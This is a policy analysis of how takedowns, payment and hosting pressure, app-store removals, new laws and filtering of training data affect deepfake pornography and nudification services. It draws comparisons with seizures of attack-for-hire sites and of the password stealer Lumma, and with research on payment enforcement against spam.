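*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) looks for displacement on 4chan and two large pornography sites, which it calls Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. It uses weekly counts of posts from November 2024 to September 2025. Where accounts had names, it also counts newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months.

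It is hard to know what would have happened without the law and the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated this using a synthetic control. For each deepfake section of a site, they found a weighted average of the site's other pornographic sections that matched the deepfake section's past activity. For example, if the best match were 60% of a section with 2,000 weekly posts and 40% of one with 500, the synthetic control would have 1,400 weekly posts. They kept the same weights after April 28, when the House passed the bill, and treated any gap between the real section and its control as the effect.

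They checked the results with placebo tests, repeating the procedure for each ordinary section as if the law and the closure had targeted it. For each section, they divided the average squared gap from its control after April 28 by the average squared gap before. The ratio for Website A's posts was 79, so the typical gap was about nine times as large afterward. If the real deepfake section ranks first among 27 tests, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

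| Section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo tests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
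| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

Compared with each section's average over the whole study, the gap is about half of roughly 1,500 posts a week on Website A, a third of roughly 10,000 on 4chan's request board and a tenth of roughly 900 in Website B's AI category. On 4chan, 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for synthetic intimate imagery, though the weekly counts also include replies.

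### How much of the rise came from the closure?

The closure of MrDeepFakes could not have started the rise in posts on Website A, which began rising above the control in mid-March, about seven weeks before its closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with a start date of March 16, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week, but the ratio of squared gaps rose from 79 to 635, so a March start seems to fit the data better than one in late April. People may have anticipated the American law, reacted to the British one, or had some other reason to post more.

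Website A is the closest match to MrDeepFakes because it limits its deepfake section to adults with some public profile, and MrDeepFakes claimed to allow only celebrities. If many people moved from MrDeepFakes to Website A, there should be a further jump there in May.

The evidence from the other two sites has different problems. 4chan was offline from April 14 to April 25, so some of the later increase in requests may have come from people who had been waiting to post. With only ten sections to compare, the lowest possible p-value was 0.1, which is weak evidence by the usual standard. Most of the requests also seemed to concern private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates, who were a small part of the content on MrDeepFakes.

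On Website B, the category that grew covers any AI-generated pornography, including pictures of invented people. The two categories closer to MrDeepFakes' content, "Fakes" and "Celebrities," showed no significant change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that users choose the tags, so they may just have changed how they labeled posts.

For all three sites, the method relies on the assumption that deepfake sections would have kept pace with ordinary pornography if nothing had happened. But AI tools were improving quickly in 2025, and easy video tools probably arrived that year. These improvements could have increased the number of deepfakes without affecting ordinary pornography. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't fully rule out other causes.

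They conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity around. Posting did not fall significantly in any of the deepfake sections, so a large, general drop is unlikely. The results are much weaker evidence that MrDeepFakes' users caused the increase.

### Could the total still have fallen?

To show that the total didn't fall, increases elsewhere must be at least as large as the closed site's loss, measured in the same unit. The study has no figures for MrDeepFakes in its final months, so a direct comparison isn't possible, though rough estimates can be made.

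MrDeepFakes had the fewest contributors of the sites in the study whose contributors could be counted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared its 1,880 contributors with 12,151 in Website A's deepfake section and 10,160 across three categories on Website B. MrDeepFakes had about 8% of the three sites' combined contributors. If 70% of them had moved to other sites, the total would have fallen by about 2%, and if all of them had stopped, by about 8%. Website B's categories include material that isn't deepfakes, so MrDeepFakes' true share was probably higher, but leaving out 4chan and every other site makes its share look larger than it was.

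Over the 23 weeks after April 28, the gaps on Websites A and B add up to about 2,800 newly active contributors, compared with the 1,880 people who had uploaded to MrDeepFakes by November 2023. Some people may be counted twice, because anyone who returns after two months away counts as newly active. Even so, former MrDeepFakes uploaders are unlikely to account for most of the increase. Some of the other contributors may have been its viewers or buyers, and publicity may have drawn in people with no connection to the site.

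The total number of uploads probably rose after MrDeepFakes shut down. From its opening to November 2023, the site gained an average of roughly 140 videos a week, not counting those later deleted. The rate was probably higher by 2025, but it would have needed to be about five times as high to match the 737 extra weekly posts on Website A alone. These counts are hard to compare, though, because a post may contain a single picture, while a good deepfake video could take days to make.

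Total views may well have fallen, though the study did not count views on the other sites. MrDeepFakes had fewer than 2,000 uploaders, a small share of the people who posted deepfakes, but it had about 1.5 billion views, possibly a much larger share of the audience. If the same videos reappeared on a site where fewer people saw them, the people depicted would have been somewhat better off, even though the number of posts stayed the same.

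Sellers from MrDeepFakes could have moved to ordinary marketplaces. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 listings for sexual AI services on Fiverr, a site for hiring freelancers, and 74.9% of the sellers had joined in 2025. But nothing links these sellers to MrDeepFakes, and more than half marketed to people who post on OnlyFans, a subscription site for adult content.

### Attack-for-hire sites

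Police have shut down attack-for-hire sites several times. Researchers can measure the effects of these shutdowns better than the effects of deepfake shutdowns, because the attacks leave records on other people's networks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp et al., 2019) found that after the FBI seized 15 attack-for-hire sites in December 2018, attack traffic fell only temporarily and one site soon returned at a new address.

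A larger campaign began in December 2022, when American, British and Dutch police targeted 48 services, about half of those operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 never returned. The other 25 came back at new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but those addresses had 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones.

The number of attacks also fell, by amounts that varied between sources. Weekly counts from two networks of decoy servers, which record attackers trying to use them, fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 on one network and from 80,000 to 40,000 on the other. A security company's alerts for the same general type of attack fell from 100,000 to 70,000, and the services' own published totals fell from 55 million to 45 million. All of these numbers had recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the seizures may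 have caused only part of the fall.

In May 2023, police seized the addresses of 11 services, nine of which they had already targeted the previous December. All 11 returned, about half of them within 42 hours, and the number of attacks did not change significantly. The December action had probably removed the less committed operators, and those who remained were better prepared.

Attack numbers recovered even though the sites that returned stayed much less popular, so attackers must have been using something else. Vu and colleagues suggest that new services appeared or that customers changed methods. The two biggest services, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves without growing much, and the recovery came from smaller new services. After the 2018 seizures, by contrast, one large service had absorbed much of the market. A takedown can therefore leave a market more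 or less concentrated than before.

Many users already knew of other sites. The researchers ran the warning page that replaced the seized sites. About a quarter of the 653,000 internet addresses that reached it had tried more than one of those sites.

The campaign also seems to have done some lasting damage to trust. British police set up fake attack services that warned people who registered, then announced it. Forum members began telling one another to stay away from such sites, and the belief that these services were legal became much less common. Two operators put their websites or code up for sale or looked for other work. These changes could discourage newcomers, even if committed attackers carry on.

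An earlier campaign aimed at newcomers had a longer effect than the seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police spent a few thousand pounds on search ads telling people who looked for attack services that using them was illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect ended shortly after the ads did.

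### Ransomware and password stealers

Vu and colleagues report that the ransomware group LockBit returned a week after Operation Cronos, an international police operation against it. They describe the operation as another example of police combining seizures with attempts to damage a criminal group's reputation. LockBit's quick return doesn't show how many affiliates and victims it had afterward.

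Lumma, a subscription password stealer, is a better comparison because it was disrupted in two different ways in the same year. In May 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* announced that the company had helped seize or block about 2,300 web addresses, while the U.S. Justice Department seized Lumma's central control system. The malware had infected more than 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months.

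The security company Trend Micro found that Lumma targeted only slightly fewer of its customers' accounts in May, and that the number was back to normal by July. These figures cover only Trend Micro's customers, so the worldwide dip may have been larger.

Later that year, unknown people published personal details of Lumma's alleged core members, and someone took over the group's Telegram accounts. Lumma's activity then fell sharply. TrendAI's *Shifts in the Underground* reports that customers moved mainly to two competing password stealers, Vidar and StealC. The exposure seems to have hurt Lumma more than the loss of 2,300 addresses did, perhaps because customers worried that their supplier could no longer protect itself or them.

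Lumma remained active even after this. Trend Micro saw its activity rising again the following month, and Bitdefender, another security company, observed a surge in early 2026 (Paganini, 2026, *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption*). However, Lumma may have lost ground to its competitors. Recorded Future (2026) found that Vidar outperformed the others in 2025, although it also described Lumma as resilient.

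| Target | What happened | Fall in activity | Recovery | Longer-lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 attack-for-hire sites, 2018 | Police seized addresses | Temporary fall in attacks | A few weeks | A large surviving service gained customers |
| 48 attack-for-hire services, 2022 | Police seized addresses and ran decoy sites | 20–40% fewer attacks | About six weeks | 23 services never returned, and more users feared arrest |
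| 11 attack-for-hire services, 2023 | Police seized addresses | None that was statistically significant | Services back within days | Returned sites had few visitors |
| LockBit | Police disrupted the group | No figures | Group back in a week | Unknown |
| Lumma, May 2025 | Police and Microsoft seized addresses | Slight dip in targeted accounts | One to two months | Little sign of any |
| Lumma, later in 2025 | Alleged members exposed | Sharp fall | Rising again within about a month | Some customers moved to competitors |

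### Suing or arresting the operators

An operator who can replace a web address in a day may find a court judgment or an arrest harder to deal with. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of a group of nudification sites in 2024. By the winter of 2025–26, the ten largest sites on ISD's list were getting more monthly visits than the sites named in the suit had received before it was filed. The two groups of sites differ, so this comparison can't show how the suit affected the sites it named, but nudification as a whole had clearly continued.

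Meta also sued a nudification operator in June 2025 for advertising on its platforms. Ads for other tools kept appearing, and by autumn Indicator had counted more than 25,000 nudification ads on Meta's platforms that year. Suing one advertiser does little to stop others, and operators are hard to sue because most hide their registration details.

Criminal cases can go further. In June 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey announced the first seizure of web addresses under the Take It Down Act. The two addresses belonged to a website that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. Italian police had alerted American authorities to the site, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. Acting against this one website took cooperation among three countries. Nobody has yet published figures on where its visitors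 went.

### When shutdowns last

Shutting down a site permanently is easier than reducing the misuse that went through it. When MrDeepFakes shut down, its operators said they had lost its data, and nearly half of the attack-for-hire services seized in 2022 never came back. A domain name is easier to replace than stored material, an operator or customers' confidence, so seizing the servers that hold a site's videos, accounts and payment records should do more damage than seizing its domain name.

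The fall in misuse is more likely to last when the closed tool was hard to replace. A beginner who learned from MrDeepFakes' guides may not find an equally helpful community, but someone who only wants a quick fake nude picture has more than a hundred other sites to choose from, many with free trials. I expect closing a nudification site to reduce misuse less than closing a forum that teaches people, although no study has compared the two.

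When a tool runs on users' own computers, closing the website that distributes it may slow newcomers but does little to stop existing users.

Even a short interruption prevents some harm. If attacks fall by 30% for six weeks and then return to normal, the year's total is about 3.5% lower. That is a small effect for an international police operation, but timing can increase it. Vu and colleagues point out that seizures just before Christmas or school holidays reduce attacks when they would otherwise be most common. Repeating the operation every few weeks would prevent more attacks if it kept working, but the second wave in 2023 had little effect on the number of attacks.

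## How much can hosts, app stores and payment firms do?

The operator of an abusive tool may be anonymous or abroad, but the tool still depends on ordinary companies that regulators can usually find, such as the registrar that supplies its web address and the payment firm that collects its money. Pressure on such companies works best when only a few firms provide a service and customers need weeks to switch providers. The banks that served email spammers in 2010 met both conditions, and one illegal trade collapsed after a brand owner's complaints cut it off from those banks. Nudification services also share a few suppliers, but they could replace most of them quickly, and many already take money in ways that avoid the usual checks.

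### The banks behind spam

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam emails sent between August and October 2010 and studied those that led to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these shops belonged to affiliate programs, which took the payments and shipped the goods. Independent spammers earned a commission for bringing in customers, much as promoters of nudification sites do today.

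To find out who handled the money, the researchers placed more than 100 orders. The 76 payments they could trace went to only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, with each shop weighted by how much spam advertised it. One of them, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%. The researchers could not buy from every shop, so these figures assume that all shops in a program used the same bank. Their test orders supported that assumption, with two small exceptions.

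Almost 40% of the spammers' domain names also came from a single Russian registrar. But a spammer could buy a new domain for less than a dollar and find a new host almost at once, whereas setting up a new merchant account took days or weeks. Few banks would knowingly accept such risky customers, and payment firms held back part of a seller's revenue in case buyers demanded refunds. Levchenko and colleagues therefore judged a target by what it would cost the seller to replace it, including sales lost in the meantime. By that test, the banks were a much better target than the registrar.

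### What happened when the card networks acted

In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines for banks that served illegal sellers. Brand owners could now buy a counterfeit product online and report the purchase, and the card network would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act.

For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programs for two years by repeatedly ordering from them. Merchant accounts that drew a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers next ordered from a program after one of its accounts went out of use.

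| Next order | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went to the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment went to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly made programs change banks. A program that left a bank often forfeited more than $1 million in withheld revenue, but this seldom put it out of business. Pharmacy programs were no more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than without one.

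Sellers of pirated software did much worse. After 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, no later order succeeded, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. These are small numbers, but messages from people in the trade also suggest that software sellers were in trouble. In late November 2011 one program told its affiliates that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member soon reported that all the software programs had closed. A Latvian bank that several of them used failed at about the same time, which probably made things worse.

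McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because it was thorough. One large manufacturer complained about every program and then about each new account, so even a bank that specialized in risky customers had no reason to accept the programs. The pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable, and complaints covered less of it. Some pharmacies also phoned customers before charging them, which made undercover purchases harder.

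Sellers cut off by payment firms can take cryptocurrency instead, but their customers may not follow. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) studied the leaked customer database of vDOS, an attack-for-hire site that turned to Bitcoin after researchers and police disrupted such sites' access to PayPal. Customers who had been paying by conventional means were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. The database can't show how many gave up on attacks altogether, since some may have found another service that still accepted cards, but vDOS clearly lost customers through the change.

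### What 181 nudification sites rely on

ISD looked up the technical records of the 181 nudification sites it had found. ISD doesn't suggest that any of the suppliers knew how the sites used their services. The table also includes a figure for sign-in from Indicator's separate audit of 85 sites, reported in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*.

| Service | Largest supplier | Share of sites | What a site would lose |
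|---|---|---|---|
| Page delivery and protection from attacks | Cloudflare | 58% | Speed and protection, until it joined another network |
| Domain registration | Namecheap | 36% | Its address, if the registrar suspended it |
| Security certificates | Google Trust Services | 58% | Little, since other issuers are free |
| Visitor-tracking tags | Google Tag Manager | 51% | Data on its visitors and advertising |
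| Sign-in with an existing account | Google | 62% of 85 sites | A convenient login |

Another 16% of the sites used Vercel, a web-hosting company, so two firms served about three-quarters of them. The effective number of delivery providers is between about 2.3 and 2.8, depending on how the remaining sites were divided. The sites were less concentrated, with an effective number between about 5 and 18. The estimate for sites is based on visitors and the estimate for providers is based on the number of sites served, but the gap is large enough to suggest that delivery is more concentrated.

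Cloudflare has said that about 20% of all websites use its network, so nudification sites are almost three times as likely to use it as websites in general. This doesn't show that Cloudflare particularly suits abusers, because the 20% includes huge numbers of neglected or tiny sites whose owners, unlike those of busy new commercial sites, have no reason to want protection. A fairer comparison would be with recently launched AI tools that have similar traffic, which ISD did not examine. The figure for nudification sites may also count one operator's choice several times, since nine of the domains shared an internet address and icon.

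The certificate figure adds little because the two 58% shares probably cover many of the same sites. Cloudflare automatically obtains certificates for its customers, often from Google.

If Cloudflare and Vercel dropped these customers on the same day, many of the sites would go offline or slow down. But ISD warns that the operators use modern software that lets them quickly move a site to another supplier. MrDeepFakes closed after a service provider withdrew, but it also lost a large archive. A nudification site needs little more than its code and a model, and its operator can keep copies of both.

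### Card logos and cryptocurrency

The services have also worked on rerouting payments, though that should be harder. ISD's automated scan found the names or logos of Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14, but a name or logo doesn't prove that a company handles a site's payments. ISD also followed the checkout pages of 28 busier sites and found card payments passing through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer fills in what looks like a normal card form, and the seller receives cryptocurrency, so a bank may have trouble telling what the customer bought.

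This arrangement solves the problem vDOS had when its customers had to learn to use Bitcoin and many didn't. A nudification customer may not notice that cryptocurrency is involved.

Some sites avoid card firms more openly. One, with more than a million visitors a month, accepted 12 cryptocurrencies. It also used a public Google form to recruit "dealers", who would take customers' money in their own accounts on Venmo, Cash App and similar services. It advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for this. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize, named Estonian law in its terms, and used one company to collect the money and another to provide the service.

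Most of the nudification bots that ISD examined on Telegram accept Telegram Stars, an in-app currency, as do at least four of the 28 sites. People can buy Stars through Apple's App Store and Google Play. Both companies ban nudification apps from their stores, yet their payment systems indirectly help fund these bots. Telegram issues the currency and hosts the bots, so it is in a stronger position to act than any card firm. Wired reported in 2024 that Telegram seemed to remove bots only after journalists pointed them out, and replacements soon appeared.

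In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the main card and payment companies to actively look for sellers of these tools and stop serving them. The attorneys general mentioned the payment logos on the sellers' pages. ISD's findings suggest that many of these sites could still take cards even if a payment firm acted on every merchant account it has with them.

It is hard to say whether a few intermediaries handle most of the money. Levchenko and colleagues identified the three banks by making purchases. ISD made no purchases because the payments would have funded the services it was studying. Police could run the same test by buying credits and tracing the payments, without generating an abusive image.

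### How payment firms changed Civitai

Civitai took card payments for an on-site currency called Buzz. Its rules banned explicit deepfakes, but Ghosh and colleagues found users offering Buzz for them. Pressure from payment firms then did more than the rules had.

In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money on content depicting real people, and made that content harder to find (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Even so, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would stop taking cards on May 23. That month Civitai also banned models of real people, which it said was partly because of new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Civitai faced similar pressure from the laws and the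 payment firms at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Civitai later turned to cryptocurrency, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro.

Civitai's ban covered a lot of material. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of 221,304 items on the site, or 15%, were add-ons that reproduced a real person. Hawkins and colleagues had counted a similar number, 34,439 celebrity models. Both counts predate the ban, so they show how much Civitai had to remove but not how well it enforced the ban.

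Before the models disappeared, a group of users archived more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the add-ons in the earlier count, but people may have kept others on their own computers or shared them privately. Many users also moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which by July had announced its own restrictions on depicting celebrities, again under pressure from payment firms.

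Medeiros and colleagues looked for effects on 4chan. Mentions of models, add-ons and other resources rose for only two months, July and August 2025, and the researchers suggest that sharing may have moved to 4chan from Civitai. Their data begin on June 9, after the ban, so it is unclear whether the summer peak was higher than the level before the ban.

Users' comments about the ban may be more informative. In July, one 4chan user complained that people had needed to make new add-ons privately since the ban and that add-ons for two celebrities were impossible to find. The 156 add-ons linked from the forum's guides were a tiny fraction of what Civitai had offered. Someone willing to search or train an add-on could still get one, but a casual user could no longer pick from tens of thousands on one popular site. The ban probably did the most to deter people who wouldn't have looked elsewhere.

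### App stores

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported in January 2026 that Google Play had 55 apps that could undress women in photos and Apple's store had 47. The apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had earned $117 million, or about 17 cents a download. Some of that money went to Google and Apple. Many people may have used the apps for ordinary photo editing, so downloads are a poor measure of how many people undressed others with them.

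Both companies removed dozens of apps after the report. In March ISD could still easily find nudification apps in both stores by searching for common terms. In June the same searches found none, and ISD concluded that the companies had acted.

This is the clearest success in the evidence, though it took about five months and affects only what people can find by searching. An editor or face-swap app with weak safeguards can do the same thing without using the word "undress" in its description, and ISD saw people recommending such apps to one another online. To catch these apps, the stores would have to test what each one does with a photo.

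App stores also have influence over large companies, because a mainstream app has few other ways to reach phone users. In April 2026 NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok over sexual deepfakes. Apple has much more influence than a domain registrar, because a developer who loses an App Store listing can't buy another elsewhere.

### Advertising and search

Meta already banned ads for nudification apps when it announced further action against them in June 2025. ISD nevertheless found one ad posted more than 600 times to British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July. Meta removed some of the ads, but others seem to have run for months. Indicator counted thousands more that autumn, so Meta's rules apparently didn't end the trade, though there might have been more ads without them.

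Even perfect enforcement against ads would have had a limited direct effect. Display ads of all kinds brought 2.7% of visits to the ten largest sites in ISD's data (4.39 million of 161 million), and Facebook and Instagram together sent about 0.5%. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, since some people who went straight to a site will have seen an ad first.

Search engines sent a quarter of the visits, so ranking articles that recommend nudification apps lower would affect more people than removing ads. ISD found such articles among the top results on Google, Bing and Yahoo, including one on a website about crochet. In 2025 the 47 attorneys general also asked the three search companies to warn users and steer them away. Neither measure would reach the half of visitors who go straight to a site.

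The rewards for promoters may be worth targeting too. Two-thirds of Reddit users who mentioned a nudification app also posted a referral link, which could earn them free credits. Mentions of the most popular app fell sharply after October 2025, when its terms began to let the company cancel rewards, and most later mentions were complaints about lost credits. One site in ISD's survey ran its affiliate scheme on software sold to ordinary online shops. The software company could close the site's account, and the site would then have to rebuild its records of whom it owed money.

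### What the law now requires

Until recently, nearly all laws in this area dealt with people who made or shared images. Only five of the 63 American state laws reviewed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* explicitly covered technology companies. Newer laws put duties on platforms or ban the tools.

| Law | Date | Main rule | Does it ban the tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Removal duty from May 19, 2026 | Platforms must remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | No |
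| Minnesota's HF 1606 | Passed May 7, 2026 | Whoever controls a website or app must not let people use it to nudify images | Yes |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Offenses from February 6, 2026 | People must not create or request intimate images of adults without consent | No |
| UK Crime and Policing Act | Royal assent on April 29, 2026 | Nobody may supply nudification tools, and platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | Yes |
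| EU AI Act | Planned ban, date uncertain | Nudification tools would be illegal | Yes |

The federal removal duty doesn't cover most nudification services, because they give the image to the customer instead of publishing it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty, and Medeiros and colleagues warn that relying on one agency could make enforcement selective. Authorities first seized web addresses under the criminal part of the Act in June 2026, in the New Jersey case, but the target was a site that published deepfakes.

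Medeiros and colleagues say the EU's ban won't take effect until at least December 2027. The European Commission has proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems until the same month, so the ban may take effect earlier.

Britain has gone further than the federal government in the United States, but ISD says it is too early to judge the new offense of supplying tools. Poor compliance with an older rule gives some reason for doubt. Since July 2025, sites that show pornography to British users have had to check their ages, but only two of the 163 nudification sites that ISD could reach from Britain on April 1, 2026, did so. The regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into two image boards in March and is investigating X over Grok. App stores are still largely outside Britain's Online Safety Act, and ISD wants ministers to bring them in.

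### Should private companies decide?

A rule against sexual content can punish people who make legal adult content with consent while missing services that ignore consent. A spokesman for the Free Speech Coalition, the American adult industry's trade association, told 404 Media that Stripe had banned nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in the group's survey. He called it a slap in the face that Stripe profited from AI platforms that exploited their images. The survey may have drawn more responses from members with complaints.

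Payment firms can also affect lawful art and games. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticized pressure on the games site Itch.io, but accepted that models removed from Civitai had caused harm. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) denied that the company had evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites. It said Mastercard allows all lawful purchases and requires merchants to block unlawful ones. Even if that is true, a processor that fears a fine may interpret the requirement much more broadly than Mastercard does.

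A ban on tools partly answers this objection. Where supplying a nudification service is a crime, a payment firm doesn't have to decide whether the service is distasteful, and an adult performer's website is clearly a different business. The 2011 software complaints also offer a reasonable procedure, in which someone makes a test purchase and the card network passes specific evidence to a specific bank. It would be fairer still if merchants could appeal to someone outside the payment firm.

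General-purpose tools are harder to judge, and the wording of the law matters a lot to open-source developers. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make abusive material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a developer whose tool was used to make a deepfake, if the tool lacked reasonable safeguards. Developers of open-weight models can add safeguards but can't stop other people from removing them, so a strict reading of "reasonable" could discourage legitimate projects. Tennessee's test is safer for these developers, though a seller could try to avoid it by calling a nudification tool a photo editor.

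The more practical problem is that sites can switch quickly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reviewed earlier research and concluded that cutting off money had limited effects, because sites found other advertisers or took cryptocurrency. People who make images on their own computers with free models don't need a payment firm, although many customers of nudification sites probably lack the skill or patience to do that.

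The pirated-software sellers could also switch banks, until every new account drew another complaint. A nudification service that lost its delivery network, registrar and payment intermediary in the same week would have similar trouble switching, provided that the next suppliers also refused it. A company acting alone would mostly send the service to a competitor.

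## When is it better to act on the underlying models than on the tools?

Blocking popular tools works best against common abuse by people who won't try hard to get around the block. It does little against a rare, extreme harm, because the few people able to cause one can usually find or build another tool. For that kind of harm, it is better to act before a developer releases a model that anyone can download. But the safeguards developers can now build into such models only delay someone determined to undo them.

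People who study AI policy disagree about where to act. Some would target the few tools and intermediaries that carry most misuse and leave general-purpose models alone. Others would act earlier, through developers' choices about what to train and release. A third group stresses the benefits of open models and would count only the risk a model adds to what people can already do.

### The case for acting on tools

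A nudification site has few legitimate uses, so closing it would barely affect ordinary users. Restricting the image model behind it would also affect artists, researchers and companies with legitimate uses for it. Tools also leave evidence of actual misuse, so acting on them doesn't require predicting what a model might do, and a site blocked by mistake can be restored.

For models that are already public, acting downstream may be the only option. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, noted that many well-known image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. But they thought a crackdown on models tailored to make intimate images of people was feasible and warranted. Hosting sites could also target compressed copies of uncensored language models, since three accounts published 52% of those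 in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*.

The main weakness of acting on the tools is that users move to other ones, which let attack-for-hire traffic recover within about six weeks. Action against tools also usually begins after people have been harmed.

### The case for acting before release

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that developers can predict much of this misuse and make it harder. They searched Reddit for mentions of ten popular families of open-weight video models. Two families, Stable Video Diffusion and Wan, accounted for 86% of the mentions on three sexual forums, compared with 40% on three ordinary ones. If sexual use is a reasonable guide to nonconsensual use, as the researchers assumed, two developers' choices affect a large share of the abuse. None of the ten developers reported testing what its model could do after further training,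 although people routinely adapt open models that way.

Kamachee and colleagues' best evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the first on web data that contained a lot of sexual material, then filtered out adult content for the second. Kamachee and colleagues think the company used such content again for the third, SDXL, though it hasn't said so. The researchers counted the variants of each generation on Civitai.

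| Generation | Sexual variants | Sexual variants for each non-sexual one |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The filtered generation had about 200 times fewer sexual variants than the first. But the ratios imply that it also had about 80 times fewer non-sexual ones, roughly 930 compared with 76,000, so people largely avoided it for other uses too. Filtering was probably part of the reason, since some people complained on Reddit that it couldn't make sexual images, but they also complained about how it handled celebrities and artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues accept that design changes and community preferences may have contributed.

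The comparison is good evidence that a filtered model attracts little sexual misuse. It is weaker evidence that filtering reduces total misuse, because anyone who disliked the second generation could keep using the first. It also suggests that developers that filter can lose users to those that don't.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering is still useful once unfiltered models are public, because making abuse harder reduces harm even if it can't prevent all of it. Users' quick move from Stable Diffusion to Flux gives this some support. If the newer models were all hard to misuse, abusers would probably be stuck with older, less convincing ones. But nearly every leading developer would have to cooperate, and Wan became popular for sexual video even though Alibaba said it had filtered the model's training data.

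### Counting only the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues described several benefits of open models. People can run them without sending private data to a company, adapt them to languages that big developers neglect, and study their internal workings. Open models also let more people decide what an AI system should and shouldn't do, and they increase competition among companies that build on them.

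To weigh the risks, they proposed asking how much an open model adds to the harm people could already do with closed models or older technology. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
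5. Consider how easily new defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies its steps for assessing the added risk of open models to two kinds of misuse. It judges the added risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. It judges the added risk considerable for synthetic intimate imagery, because open models could learn to reproduce a particular person and users could easily get around any guardrails. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies it reviews had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps.

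The judgment about software flaws dates from February 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. The attacks that GLM-5.3 wrote against Firefox in 2026 involved a somewhat different task, but they are a good reason to repeat the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) agreed that the risk could rise or fall, and noted that most research on open models didn't measure added risk.

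The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that small increases can add up over successive releases even if each looks acceptable. If a type of attack became 5% more common with each new model, it would be about twice as common after fifteen releases. Comparing each model with what people could do in a fixed year, such as 2022, would make the increase visible.

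Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It has no method for weighing benefits against added risk, and it doesn't cover unforeseen dangers.

### Common abuse and rare catastrophes

Suppose people misuse AI 10,000 times a month, each misuse causes a minor harm, and 90% of the misuse goes through three tools. If the authorities block all three and half of the misuse on them moves elsewhere, the block prevents 4,500 minor harms a month (9,000 × 0.5), or 54,000 a year, which makes it well worth doing.

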